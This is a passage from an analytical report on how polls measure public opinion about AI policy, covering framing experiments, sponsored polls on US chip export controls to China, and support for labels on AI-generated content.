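On the other hand, support for government tests, audits and disclosure of training data changed by two points or less. A new kind of sample would probably have affected those results too, so some of the decline in support for the treaty may be real. A third survey of the same population would be better evidence than this comparison.

### Experiments that vary the description

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about the energy AI uses, to read one about the energy it can save, or to be in a control group that read neither. They also varied whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

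The texts had a large effect on beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5, slightly positive. The text about energy savings raised this by about 21 points, and the text about energy use lowered it by 29.

Opinions on policy moved much less. In the control group, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7 on a similar scale. Reading about energy use raised support by 5.4 points, while reading about energy savings lowered it by 4.2, though that drop could have been chance. Who delivered the message made little difference.

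The evidence for even the 5.4-point effect is fairly weak. The researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a *p*-value of 0.027. This is the probability of a result at least that large in the predicted direction if the text had no effect. A two-sided test would double the *p*-value to about 0.054, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The effect may be small partly because energy use is only one of many reasons people want AI regulated. In Chong and Druckman's model, this would mean that the text greatly changed how people evaluated AI's energy use (*v*), but that energy use had little weight (*w*) in their opinion on regulation. Support changed more for a policy closer to the text's subject. After people read a text about energy savings, which was largely about energy use in buildings, support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling rose by 15 points.

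A conjoint experiment such as the one by Lundgren and Tallberg doesn't test framing, because each change to a proposal produces a different rule.

Naming the party or politician behind a rule can also change how people answer, because it lets them respond without judging the rule itself. For a long time, people had few such cues about AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in three states. They found that the parties could cooperate early on partly because neither had a settled position, and that cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects on which they already disagreed.

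Their evidence is about lawmakers, but voters often follow their party on subjects they know little about. If so, polls that name a rule's sponsors will increasingly measure opinions of the sponsors. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which respondents saw public figures' statements about AI in random order and without the speakers' names. This shows how people react to the words alone. In a real debate they would usually know who was speaking, so they might react differently.

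Survey experiments may also exaggerate the effect messages have elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared persuasion inside and outside a survey on the topic of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In a survey experiment with 1,406 people, one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their existing view moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion outside the survey had little effect, possibly because participants rarely ended up in a persuasive conversation. In a survey, everyone gets the message and answers a question about it straight away.

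### A message about China, before and after

Rivalry with China is probably the most common argument against restricting AI in the United States. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a group associated with the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, suggests that the argument is persuasive. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters asked people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for allowing rapid development rose to 33%.

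Everybody in the poll heard the message, so there is no way to know whether it was what turned 16% of people against limits. Asking the question again may itself have changed some answers. The pollsters also asked whether Chinese leadership in AI was a bigger risk than rapid American development, and whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement. If those questions came in between, they could have changed answers too. The group's summary also describes the options differently the second time, with "Americans" developing AI "as quickly as possible".

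A comparison group would have dealt with most of these problems. Suppose the pollsters had given half the sample a neutral text of the same length and asked that half the question twice as well. If support for limits fell by 16 points among people who read about China and by 5 points among the others, the message would account for the difference:

effect of the message = 16 − 5 = 11 points

In an experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe told all respondents that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned some respondents to read one of three short news articles, including a nationalist one, and used the rest as a comparison group. They concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the policy trade-offs.

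Even with a comparison group, the New Majority poll would have measured only how people respond to a one-sided message. Other pollsters have asked about stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China in the same question. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI, even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. The word "potentially" in the question makes losing the lead sound milder than if the loss were certain.

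Response options can also frame a question. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey that used a scale from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest", which reminds people of the national interest before they answer. The surveys differ in other ways, so the scale may not explain why their headlines sound so different.

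### Polls with a sponsor

A campaign group that pays for a poll can choose which alternatives its preferred policy is compared with. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is based on a survey that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between ways of regulating advanced AI. They chose "mandatory safety and security standards" every time it was an option, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). That phrase mentions the policy's benefits but not its drawbacks. A rival option such as "rules that let American companies move quickly" would be just as loaded in the other direction. The institute published the full wording of its questions, so readers can judge each comparison.

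A poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include actors, musicians and writers, found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American leadership over China in technology. The coalition's members have an obvious interest in copyright, and *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports the result without the wording of the questions. The finding may well be right, but without that wording readers can't tell whether the poll described the three goals in equally attractive terms.

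Loaded wording can change which side leads when opinion is closely divided, or make a vague preference look like a firm demand for a particular bill, but it is less likely to reverse a large majority. The sponsor of the New Majority poll warned that limits on AI might help China take the lead, yet after its message about China, people still preferred limits to fast development by 50% to 33%. TIME reported that the AI Policy Institute, which wants more regulation, also found that most voters were sceptical of the argument for racing China. Because the two groups have opposite aims but reached similar findings, neither group's wording is likely to fully explain the results.

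University surveys are another check on campaign groups' polls. In 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that concern about AI was bipartisan. This makes it less likely that campaign groups invented the concern, though it can't confirm their figures for particular rules.

A sponsor can also try several wordings and publish only the most favorable result. Advocates routinely test messages, and some of this work is public. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* describes interviews, group discussions and experiments with 8,255 American adults, meant to find language that builds support for the institute's goals. Such testing is a sensible way to plan a campaign, but the support recorded with the most successful wording is a poor measure of what the public thinks.

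When a sponsor tests several wordings, the highest result tends to overstate support by chance alone. Suppose it tries ten wordings on 1,000 people each, and true support is 55% for all of them. The highest result will be about 57% on average. If some wordings do raise support, the highest result will be higher still. Readers can correct for this only if the sponsor publishes every version it tried.

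## Chip export controls

Three American polls on AI chip exports, taken between May 2025 and June 2026, put support for limits at 37%, 60% to 66%, and 91%. Opinion may have changed over that period, but the polls also differed in the rules they covered, the amount of information they gave respondents and how they handled the undecided.

### Three ways to ask about chip sales

YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), a survey of 1,140 adult citizens in late May 2025, gave respondents the least background. It asked whether they would support or oppose "Ending limits on where American AI chips can be sold around the world", without explaining the limits. 30% supported ending them, 37% were opposed and 34% were not sure. Of the 17 other policies on the survey's list, more respondents were unsure about only three, including lifting sanctions on Syria and raising the estate-tax exemption.

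The AI Policy Institute, which wants more AI regulation, polled 1,023 likely voters in June 2026 on three bills before Congress, describing each in a sentence. The Chip Security Act, which 60% supported, would require exporters to carry out extra checks and report evidence of chips reaching "banned countries or users". The MATCH Act, which 63% supported, would hold companies in allied countries to the American rules against "selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China". The AI OVERWATCH Act, which 66% supported, would "strengthen congressional oversight" of chip exports to "countries of concern". No more than 15% opposed any of the bills. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, interpreted the results as support for "smart export controls".

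American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters with YouGov in early May 2026, shortly before President Trump travelled to Beijing. Respondents were given arguments on both sides and made their decision in two steps. Of these voters, 58% wanted no AI chips sold to China, 33% would sell only less advanced ones and 9% would sell the most advanced.

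| | Ending limits (May 2025) | Three bills (June 2026) | Two-step question (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Adult citizens | Likely voters | Registered voters |
| Buyers mentioned | Anyone "around the world" | "Banned countries or users", China, "countries of concern" | China |
| Reasons given | None | Implied by the description | For and against |
| "Not sure" offered | Yes | Yes | No |
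| For limits | 37% | 60% to 66% | 58% for a full ban, 33% for a partial one |
| Against | 30% | 13% to 15% | 9% |
| Not sure | 34% | 21% to 24% | n/a |

YouGov supplied the respondents for both the 2025 survey and the American Compass poll, so the choice of panel company can't explain the difference in their results.

### How American Compass combined the answers

American Compass told respondents that in AI chips "the United States is far ahead of China", then required them to choose between two views on selling the chips to China. One view was that the United States should allow sales so that American companies come to lead the Chinese market, which would give the United States a strategic advantage. The other was that it should prohibit sales to keep the largest possible lead, and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway.

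The poll then described a compromise of selling China chips "a year or two behind the most advanced ones". In its description, supporters think American companies could win Chinese customers while the US stayed far ahead, and critics think the compromise would speed up Chinese AI and still push China to develop its own chips. This time, the answer options depended on each respondent's earlier answer.

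| Initial answer | Answer after hearing about the compromise | Final group |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | Sell the most advanced chips | Sell the most advanced (9%) |
| Sell | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell less advanced only (33%) |
| Prohibit | Sell less advanced chips | Sell less advanced only (33%) |
| Prohibit | Prohibit the sale of any AI chips | Prohibit any sale (58%) |

The 33% therefore mixes people who initially wanted sales with people who initially wanted a ban. American Compass published only the final groups, so the share who initially chose "prohibit" could be anywhere from 58% to 91%. If it was close to 58%, almost everyone who wanted a ban stuck to it. If it was close to 91%, more than a third of them gave it up when offered a compromise, which would make support for a total ban look much less firm.

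The arguments weren't quite balanced. The case for prohibition included a rebuttal of the case for sales, but the case for sales included no response to the worry about losing the lead. The point about China developing its own chips appeared only as an objection to the compromise. It applies at least as well to a total ban, since China would have even more reason to make its own chips if it couldn't buy any American ones. Someone who had chosen "prohibit" could act on the objection only by switching to the total ban.

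If the published order follows the questionnaire, people had also just rated how much six aspects of Chinese progress in AI worried them, including hacking, surveillance and military use. All of this may have raised support for the strictest option. It is less likely to have produced the 91% who rejected selling the most advanced chips, since a respondent uneasy about a ban could easily have started with "sell".

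The compromise is also the option closest to current American policy, which allows sales of some older chips but generally not the newest. So 58% in effect chose stricter rules than the current ones, and 9% chose looser rules. But the poll didn't describe current policy, so few respondents can have been judging it. The phrase "any AI chips" is also very broad, because ordinary phones and laptops now contain processors designed to run AI.

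### What wording can explain

Part of the gap between the polls comes from undecided respondents. Among people who gave an opinion in 2025, 55% wanted to keep the limits. The equivalent figures for the three bills in 2026 were 80% to 84%, so the gap is still at least 25 points.

The two polls also worded their questions in opposite directions, so people who agree with whatever a pollster puts to them counted against limits in 2025 and in favour of them in June 2026. Mercer's test of bogus respondents found that such people made up 7% of an opt-in sample. If they added 7 points to "support" in both polls, removing them would give 62% for keeping limits in 2025 and 78% for the Chip Security Act, a gap of 16 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because the AI Policy Institute adjusted its results for failed attention checks.

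Much of the rest probably reflects the rules themselves. Limits on sales "around the world" could affect a buyer in Canada or Germany, so a person can want to end them and still refuse to sell to China. The Chip Security Act question is about catching sales to buyers the government has already banned, so anyone who opposes the act has to oppose enforcing an existing rule. Unsurprisingly, only 15% did, and we can't infer much from that figure about how many people would have wanted the ban itself.

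A rough check using YouGov's 2025 tables suggests that polling voters instead of all adults makes only a small difference. Voters tend to follow politics more closely than other adults, so more of them could have firm views. Combining the people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, in proportion to their share of the vote, gives about 30% for ending the limits, 40% against and 30% not sure. Opposition to ending the limits is only 3 points higher in this group than among all adult citizens.

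The date is harder to rule out, because none of these pollsters repeated another's question. One clue comes from YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), which asked 1,068 adult citizens in May 2026 whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, again without any explanation. Only 10% thought they should, 53% thought they should not and 36% were not sure.

About as many people were undecided as a year earlier, so few additional Americans seem to have formed an opinion on exporting AI technology despite a year of news about chips and China. Yet 84% of those with an opinion were against sharing it, compared with 55% who wanted to keep the chip limits in 2025. The question contained no arguments, so the words "Chinese companies" may have been enough to make people oppose sharing.

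This comparison is loose because sharing research differs from selling chips. A pollster could test the idea properly by asking half a sample about selling AI chips "around the world" and the other half, on the same day, about selling them "to China". The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much support for chip controls depends on who the buyer is.

### Party and age

Support for chip export controls was higher among Democrats in 2025 and among Republicans in 2026. In May 2025, 46% of Democrats opposed ending the limits, compared with 33% of Republicans. In 2026, Republican support for each of the three bills was 9 to 18 points higher than Democratic support, and 67% of Republicans wanted a total ban on chip sales to China, compared with 50% of Democrats.

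The most likely reason is that some people in 2025 were judging the president. A week before that survey, the Commerce Department had announced that it would scrap a Biden administration rule capping chip sales to most countries. YouGov didn't mention the announcement or name Trump, but many of the other policies in the list were things his administration was doing or considering. One was to start calling the Persian Gulf the Arabian Gulf. Few Americans are likely to have had a settled view on that, but Democrats opposed the new name by 53 points, while Republicans favoured it by 6.

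The partisan gap on chips was much smaller than that, and the explanation is a guess. If the guess is right, Republican support for controls could weaken when a poll question says that Trump has decided to allow a sale. Questions about bills in Congress wouldn't reveal this.

Of the three bills, the MATCH Act had the largest partisan gap, with 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats in favour, possibly in part because its description was the only one that named China. It was also the only bill that put pressure on allies, which Republicans may have liked for its own sake. The parties barely differed when the AI Policy Institute asked which goal should come first for advanced chips. Restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security" was chosen by 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats.

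Age differences are more consistent. In 2025, people aged 65 and over opposed ending the limits by 43% to 26%, while those aged 30 to 44 were evenly split. The pattern was similar in the American Compass results, where people born between 1997 and 2006 (Gen Z) were the least likely to want a total ban.

| | Want to encourage Chinese investment in the US | Net hostility to China (points) | Want to ban all AI chip sales to China |
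|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 42 | 58% |
| Democrats | 57% | 24 | 50% |
| Independents | 37% | 46 | 55% |
| Republicans | 26% | 62 | 67% |
| Gen Z | 68% | 22 | 39% |
| Millennials (born 1981–1996) | 53% | 32 | 45% |
| Gen X (born 1965–1980) | 33% | 41 | 65% |
| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 26% | 60 | 69% |

Net hostility is the share who called China a rival or an adversary, minus the share who called it an ally or a potential partner. The table leaves out the oldest group, people born before 1946, because only 43 of them took the poll. The Gen Z figures come from only 122 people, so their margin of error is about 9 points before accounting for weighting. But a 30-point difference between Gen Z and baby boomers is too large to be due to chance.

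These polls can't show whether younger Americans will keep their views as they get older. People who grew up with Chinese-made phones and apps may always see China differently from people who remember the Cold War, or they may become more suspicious of it with age, as earlier generations perhaps did.

American Compass says the total ban has majority support "across political parties", but the chart shows exactly 50% among Democrats, who are better described as evenly divided between a total ban and some sales. Support for at least some limit on sales appears broader, since only 12% of Democrats and 12% of Gen Z would sell China the most advanced chips.

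### What people think of China, and which arguments persuade them

Groups that see China as hostile are more likely to want a total ban, as the table shows, though not always. Gen X was slightly less hostile to China than independents were, but 10 points more likely to want the ban. Comparing groups can't prove that hostility causes the support, because older people, for example, may dislike China and distrust technology exports for separate reasons.

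Dislike of China can't be the whole explanation, because many people who welcome other business with China oppose exporting chips to it. A majority of Democrats and two thirds of Gen Z wanted Chinese companies to invest and build factories in the United States. Similarly, in the May 2026 YouGov survey, 39% thought American companies should share medical research with Chinese ones, while 10% thought they should share AI research. The same people answered both questions, so neither the date nor the sample can account for the difference.

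A belief that sales to Chinese companies end up helping the Chinese army might explain this. American Compass asked whether private companies in China are separate from its military, so that Americans can deal with one and avoid the other, or whether the Communist Party controls both. Seventy percent chose the second view, including majorities of every political party and every generation (58% of Gen Z). That figure is probably too high, because the question first raised the worry about helping China's military and respondents had to choose between the two views. Still, someone with this belief could easily welcome a Chinese car factory in Ohio and oppose selling China a powerful chip.

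The wish to win an AI race seems to matter less. In American Compass's chart, 50% of Americans call winning the race very (32%) or somewhat (18%) important. The summary gives the total as 54%, which looks like a mistake because the main text also describes an even split. A quarter of respondents chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress.

Half the sample didn't call winning the race important, but only 9% would sell China the most advanced chips, so at least 41% of respondents must have wanted to withhold those chips without thinking it important to win.

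The poll also asked the 909 people who favoured a full or partial ban which argument for restrictions they found most compelling.

| Argument for restricting sales | Would sell less advanced chips only | Would ban all sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime | 26% | 44% |
| China takes American companies' technology and then pushes them out | 29% | 18% |
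| The US is in a race with China and should build the biggest possible lead | 18% | 17% |
| None of these are good arguments | 27% | 21% |

Across both groups, about 37% chose the danger of the technology, 22% chose technology theft and 17% chose the race. The race argument came last, although keeping "the biggest possible lead" was the main reason for a ban in the original question. If many people had supported the ban for that reason, more would presumably have chosen it here. Most may already have had their own reason, or a general feeling that selling AI chips to China is unwise.

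Nearly a quarter rejected all three arguments and supported restrictions anyway. Some of these people may have had another reason that wasn't on the list, such as wanting the chips for American buyers. Others may have had no real opinion and invented an answer on the spot. People could name only one argument, so someone convinced by all three appears in the table under just one.

Younger people worry less about Chinese AI in general. For each of six possible problems, American Compass subtracted the share who were not very concerned from the share who were. The result ranged from 51 to 83 points among baby boomers and from −4 to 38 among Gen Z. The generation that sees the least danger is also the least keen on a total ban, which fits the finding that danger is the most persuasive argument.

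### Banning chips while seeking a deal

When asked what Trump should do in Beijing, 66% of the American Compass respondents wanted him to "try to get a deal that will increase economic cooperation", while 12% wanted a hard line that would further separate the U.S. and Chinese economies. The think tank called 39% of respondents "China Hawks" because they took the tougher position on all three of its questions about China's intentions, Chinese investment and chip sales. Even this group preferred a deal to a hard line, by 55% to 24%.

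Since 91% opposed selling the most advanced chips and 66% wanted a deal, at least 57% of the sample must have held both views. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*, reports a similar combination from a poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos that month. Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but wanted to keep strong trade ties and lower tariffs to hold down prices.

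But the 66% partly reflects the options people were given. American Compass offered two directions for the relationship and no option to keep it the same. Two weeks later, YouGov asked whether the United States should seek a closer or more distant relationship with China, and included "no change" as an answer. In that poll, 35% said closer, 15% said more distant and 22% wanted no change. Trump's visit had taken place by then, which may have affected the answers, and "a deal" may sound more attractive than "a closer relationship". In both polls, clearly more people wanted closer ties than more distant ones.

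Even before the recent disputes, Americans also made an exception for chips in their support for trade. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2023) surveyed 3,242 adults that September and found that 74% thought international trade was good for the American economy. Yet only 29% wanted the United States to buy chips from any country that makes them, including China, while 80% favoured buying from allies and friendly countries. The chip questions were about imports, where the worry is depending on a rival for supplies, whereas an export ban responds to the worry that a rival will use the product.

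People can consistently want both a trade deal with China and a chip ban if the two governments can leave chips out of the negotiations. Having both becomes harder if China asks for chips in return for a deal. A pollster could ask people whether they would still want an agreement that lowered tariffs if it also allowed China to buy advanced AI chips. The American Compass poll had separate questions about the deal and the chips, so its results can't show which of the two respondents would give up.

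### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026, a scandal at Nvidia made chip exports front-page news. According to Newsweek's *Poll of the Day* (2026), the chief executive, Jensen Huang, was accused of an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore firm Megaspeed, whom American intelligence officials believe to be a Chinese spy. It then emerged that the Commerce Department had delayed blacklisting Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. PBS News reported in December that he disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

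The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,628 citizens between 13 and 16 November, while Huang was out of the job. *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (YouGov, 2026) reports that more than half thought the affair had compromised national security and 17% thought it had not. Respondents also gave their opinions of Huang and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said whether Trump should keep or fire Lutnick.

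These questions measure reactions to the scandal. The 54% who think the affair damaged national security could include people who want stricter export controls, people who think the controls are fine and one executive behaved badly, and people who think licensing doesn't work when officials can delay a decision.

Questions about Huang's return are even further from export policy because they bring in the president. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) found that 19% of Americans approved of Trump's involvement in the reinstatement at the end of November and 60% disapproved. A few days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* found that 32% of 1,121 likely voters thought the administration's role was justified, 48% thought it was not and 21% were not sure. The favourable share was 13 points higher in the Rasmussen poll, which asked about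 justification rather than approval and surveyed likely voters rather than adults in general, but people's feelings about Trump probably influenced the answers to both.

YouGov's *Huang out* reports that Nvidia's brand image in the United States suffered too. This could affect the politics of export controls, since Nvidia has been one of the most prominent opponents of tighter rules and its arguments may now be less persuasive. However, people who like the company less don't necessarily want a law against its sales.

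Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), a press release of 23 November, comes closest to a policy finding. It reported that voters wanted to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China and supported government investigations. This is still narrower than a question about export controls, because someone could want to stop one company's sales during an investigation and be happy for them to resume afterwards, or for another company to sell chips to China instead.

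A pollster would have to repeat a question from before November, with the same wording and the same kind of sample, to find out whether the affair changed opinion on chip controls. The AI Policy Institute's polling on the three bills would be a good choice because its June results give a baseline for each party. If each poll had a margin of error of 3.9 points, support would have to change by more than about 5.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

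Newsweek also invited its readers to vote on whether Trump should fire Lutnick, in an article describing the events as what "looks like a major blow to American national security". Anyone who came across the page could vote, so the results represent only the people who chose to, and quotas and weights can't correct for that. The same is true of open online votes about American sanctions that Chinese state media put to their readers.

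### Costs, and people outside the United States

None of these polls fully described the drawbacks of the controls. American Compass mentioned the chance for American companies to lead the Chinese market, but didn't estimate the sales they would lose or mention jobs or Chinese retaliation. The descriptions of the three bills mentioned no drawbacks, although the Chip Security Act would give exporters more work and the MATCH Act could anger allies.

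The AI Policy Institute came closest to posing a trade-off when it asked voters which goal should have priority for advanced chips. Restricting sales "when needed" for national security got 64%, while helping American companies "sell more technology and compete in global markets" got 25%. The phrase "when needed" assumes that a restriction is necessary, but the dispute is usually about whether a particular sale is dangerous enough to stop. Even a chief executive who opposes nearly every current control could choose the security option, so the more notable result is that a quarter of voters still put sales first.

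A conjoint experiment would be a better test. Researchers could show people pairs of export rules that differ in which chips they cover, how much revenue American companies would lose, whether allies take part and whether China responds by cutting off minerals that American factories need. If people kept choosing the stricter rule as the losses grew, that result would be more useful to a government than any of the percentages above. If they switched to the looser rule while the losses were still modest, a government could expect support to fade once people noticed the losses.

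All the results here also come from Americans, who live in the country that writes the rules. Among likely American voters, 63% support the MATCH Act's requirement that allied companies follow American controls, a rule whose direct costs would fall largely on companies abroad. A Dutch respondent would see the same rule as pressure from a foreign government on ASML, one of the Netherlands' most valuable companies. The rule would also affect Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, which supply memory for AI chips, and makers of chipmaking equipment in Japan.

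Taiwanese opinion on chip export controls could go either way. TSMC's factories earn the island a lot of money, and many Taiwanese hope that the world's dependence on them makes an invasion less likely. A voter there might favour strict controls because China threatens Taiwan, or oppose them because they make TSMC lose customers. American polls can't show which view is more common. Translating an American question word for word would not measure the same attitude, since "we should sell AI chips to China" means something different to people who live within range of Chinese missiles.

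## Labels on AI-generated images and other content

In American polls, fewer people oppose labels on AI-generated content than oppose any of the three chip bills. Labels are also easier to test than chip controls or weapons treaties, because researchers can put a label on a post and measure whether people believe the post.

### How many people want labels

According to Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, 71% of 1,509 American adults surveyed in July and August 2025 favoured "requiring clear labels when content has been generated or heavily modified by AI", and half of respondents strongly favoured this. Another 6% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

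Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports higher support in a survey that the polling firm Ipsos conducted later that August, in which 84% agreed that AI-generated content on social media should be "clearly labeled and watermarked". The format probably explains part of the gap. About half the respondents in each survey chose the strongest answer in favour, so nearly all of the difference is in the milder answer, which 21% chose in the Verasight poll and 32% in the Boston University one. We would expect people who go along with most statements to choose a mild "agree". All five statements that Boston University published called for some new protection, and at least 75% agreed with each.

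The statement also combined labels with watermarks, so respondents who wanted one without the other had no way to say so.

Support for labels was less lopsided for election content. YouGov (2024) asked 3,338 American adults that September about requiring labels on deceptive AI-generated material in political advertisements, and found that 62% were in favour and 17% were against. On the same day, YouGov asked whether popular websites should have to remove or label such material within three days of a complaint, and 12% were opposed. Some people may have opposed labels on deceptive advertisements because they wanted a ban, and others because they expected officials to use the rule against their own party.

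These polls show that people approve of labels, but not how much they care about them. For the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer* (2026), pollsters asked people in the EU about their priorities for tackling false or misleading information. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, 44% chose tougher sanctions for illegal content, 40% stronger rules for platforms and 38% clear labels on AI-generated or manipulated content. The shares add up to more than 100%, so people could pick more than one. Those who didn't pick labels may still like them, but the result suggests that many Europeans see sanctions or platform rules as a higher priority.

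Many more people worry about the problem. In another survey, the European Commission (2026) found that 87% of Europeans thought online manipulation, including deepfakes, was a threat to democracy.

### Videos, sounds and news

Support also depends on the kind of content. In March 2024, the polling firm HarrisX asked 1,082 American adults whether the law should require labels on several kinds of AI-generated material. The Blaze reported that 74% wanted labels on videos and 72% on photos, while support was lowest for sounds and captions, at 61%.

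The same people also watched four clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and four of real footage, and guessed whether each was real or AI-generated. A majority guessed correctly for only two of the eight, according to HarrisX's *Sora AI Videos Easily Confused with Real Footage in Survey Test*. If this test came before the policy questions, it may have raised support for labels on videos in particular.

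People also want to know when AI is used in entertainment, even though entertainment usually carries little risk of misleading them about real events. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used to Create Media* (2026) cites a survey by Hub Entertainment Research in which 93% of American consumers thought viewers should know if a company used AI to make a show or film, and 72% thought companies should always disclose it. Many may have been thinking about actors' jobs or the skill that goes into a film.

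There is little evidence from Asia. *Transparency always wins* (2026), an article in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune, reports a global commercial study in which 86% of consumers wanted AI-generated content to be disclosed. About half would accept such content in entertainment (53%) or advertising (47%), but only 21% would accept it in news. The article suggests that a deepfake video of President Marcos gives Filipinos particular reason to care, but a global average can't show what people in the Philippines or any other Asian country think.

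### Who should add the label, and to what

Neither Verasight nor Boston University told respondents who would have to label the content. Data for Progress' *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes two American surveys from 2024 that specified who would be responsible. In one, between 81% and 85% of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI companies should have to label content used to influence an election. In the other, at least 80% of each group thought anyone who makes a fake of a person saying or doing something should have to disclose it. Respondents may want both duties, or they may approve of any duty that falls on somebody else. A conjoint experiment could make them choose between the two duties.

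Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held five focus groups on labelling AI-generated content with 18 people from the United States and eight EU countries. Half of the participants worried that whoever ran a labelling system would abuse the power. Participants disagreed about who should be in charge, and their suggestions included platforms, AI companies, the people who post the content, a central organisation, and volunteers who add notes to posts. Some wanted a law because they didn't trust voluntary promises.

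The researchers then explained three ways a platform can identify an AI-generated image: the user can declare it, the file's metadata can record it, or detection software can estimate whether it is AI-generated. Many participants preferred metadata, mainly because they disliked the other two more, though some were surprised at how easily people can remove it. Participants trusted users' declarations least, because anyone who wants to deceive can choose not to declare an image. Most social media platforms nevertheless rely heavily on users to declare AI-generated content.

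Participants also struggled to agree on what needs a label. One didn't care about pictures of dogs, pies or cars but wanted labels on images of politicians and global events. Others pointed out that nobody could reliably separate the two kinds of image, and most concluded that every AI-generated image should have a label. The EU's labelling duty is narrower, covering deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest from August 2026, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

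Participants were more divided on photographs edited with AI. A few thought that filters and small background changes needed no label, while others wanted one for any AI edit, because even a subtle change can alter what a picture means. Some suggested a separate label such as "edited with AI". *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar wish among its 105 participants, nearly all American undergraduates. In answers to open questions, 24% wanted to know whether AI had made the whole image or only part of it.

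People who favour labels on "heavily modified" content may have quite different rules in mind. The difference matters in practice. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures.

### What people think about mistakes and costs

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU. Among those who had seen labels during the survey, 48% thought a missing label on an AI image was as bad as a wrong label on a real photograph, 34% thought the missing label was worse, and 17% thought the wrong label was worse. In the focus groups, some participants would put up with occasional errors, but one wanted "zero error".

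People find it hard to tell how accurate a labelling system is. In one survey group, every label was correct, yet 67% of participants said they had noticed AI images without a label. In another group, where a third of the AI images had no label, 72% said so. Some participants may have got the idea from the question itself. Even so, a platform that greatly improved its labelling might get little credit for it.

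None of the polls asked about drawbacks, such as having to label one's own posts or losing readers because of the label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms apply EU law, notes that some researchers have found less engagement with AI-labelled content, which could discourage people from disclosing that they used AI. Respondents who want labels on other people's pictures might feel differently about a rule that reduced their own audience.

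### Labels on misleading images

A label can describe how an image was made (a process label) or warn people that the image might mislead them (a harm label). *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared both types in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in late 2023.

Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The researchers randomly chose whether the post had a label, and which one. Participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

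Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief the most, by 0.34, which would move a typical person to about the 37th percentile.

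The "AI-generated" label had little effect on people's stated willingness to share the post, which fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. Both changes could easily be due to chance. People share posts they find funny or interesting as well as posts they believe, so a label can make them doubt a fake without stopping it from spreading.

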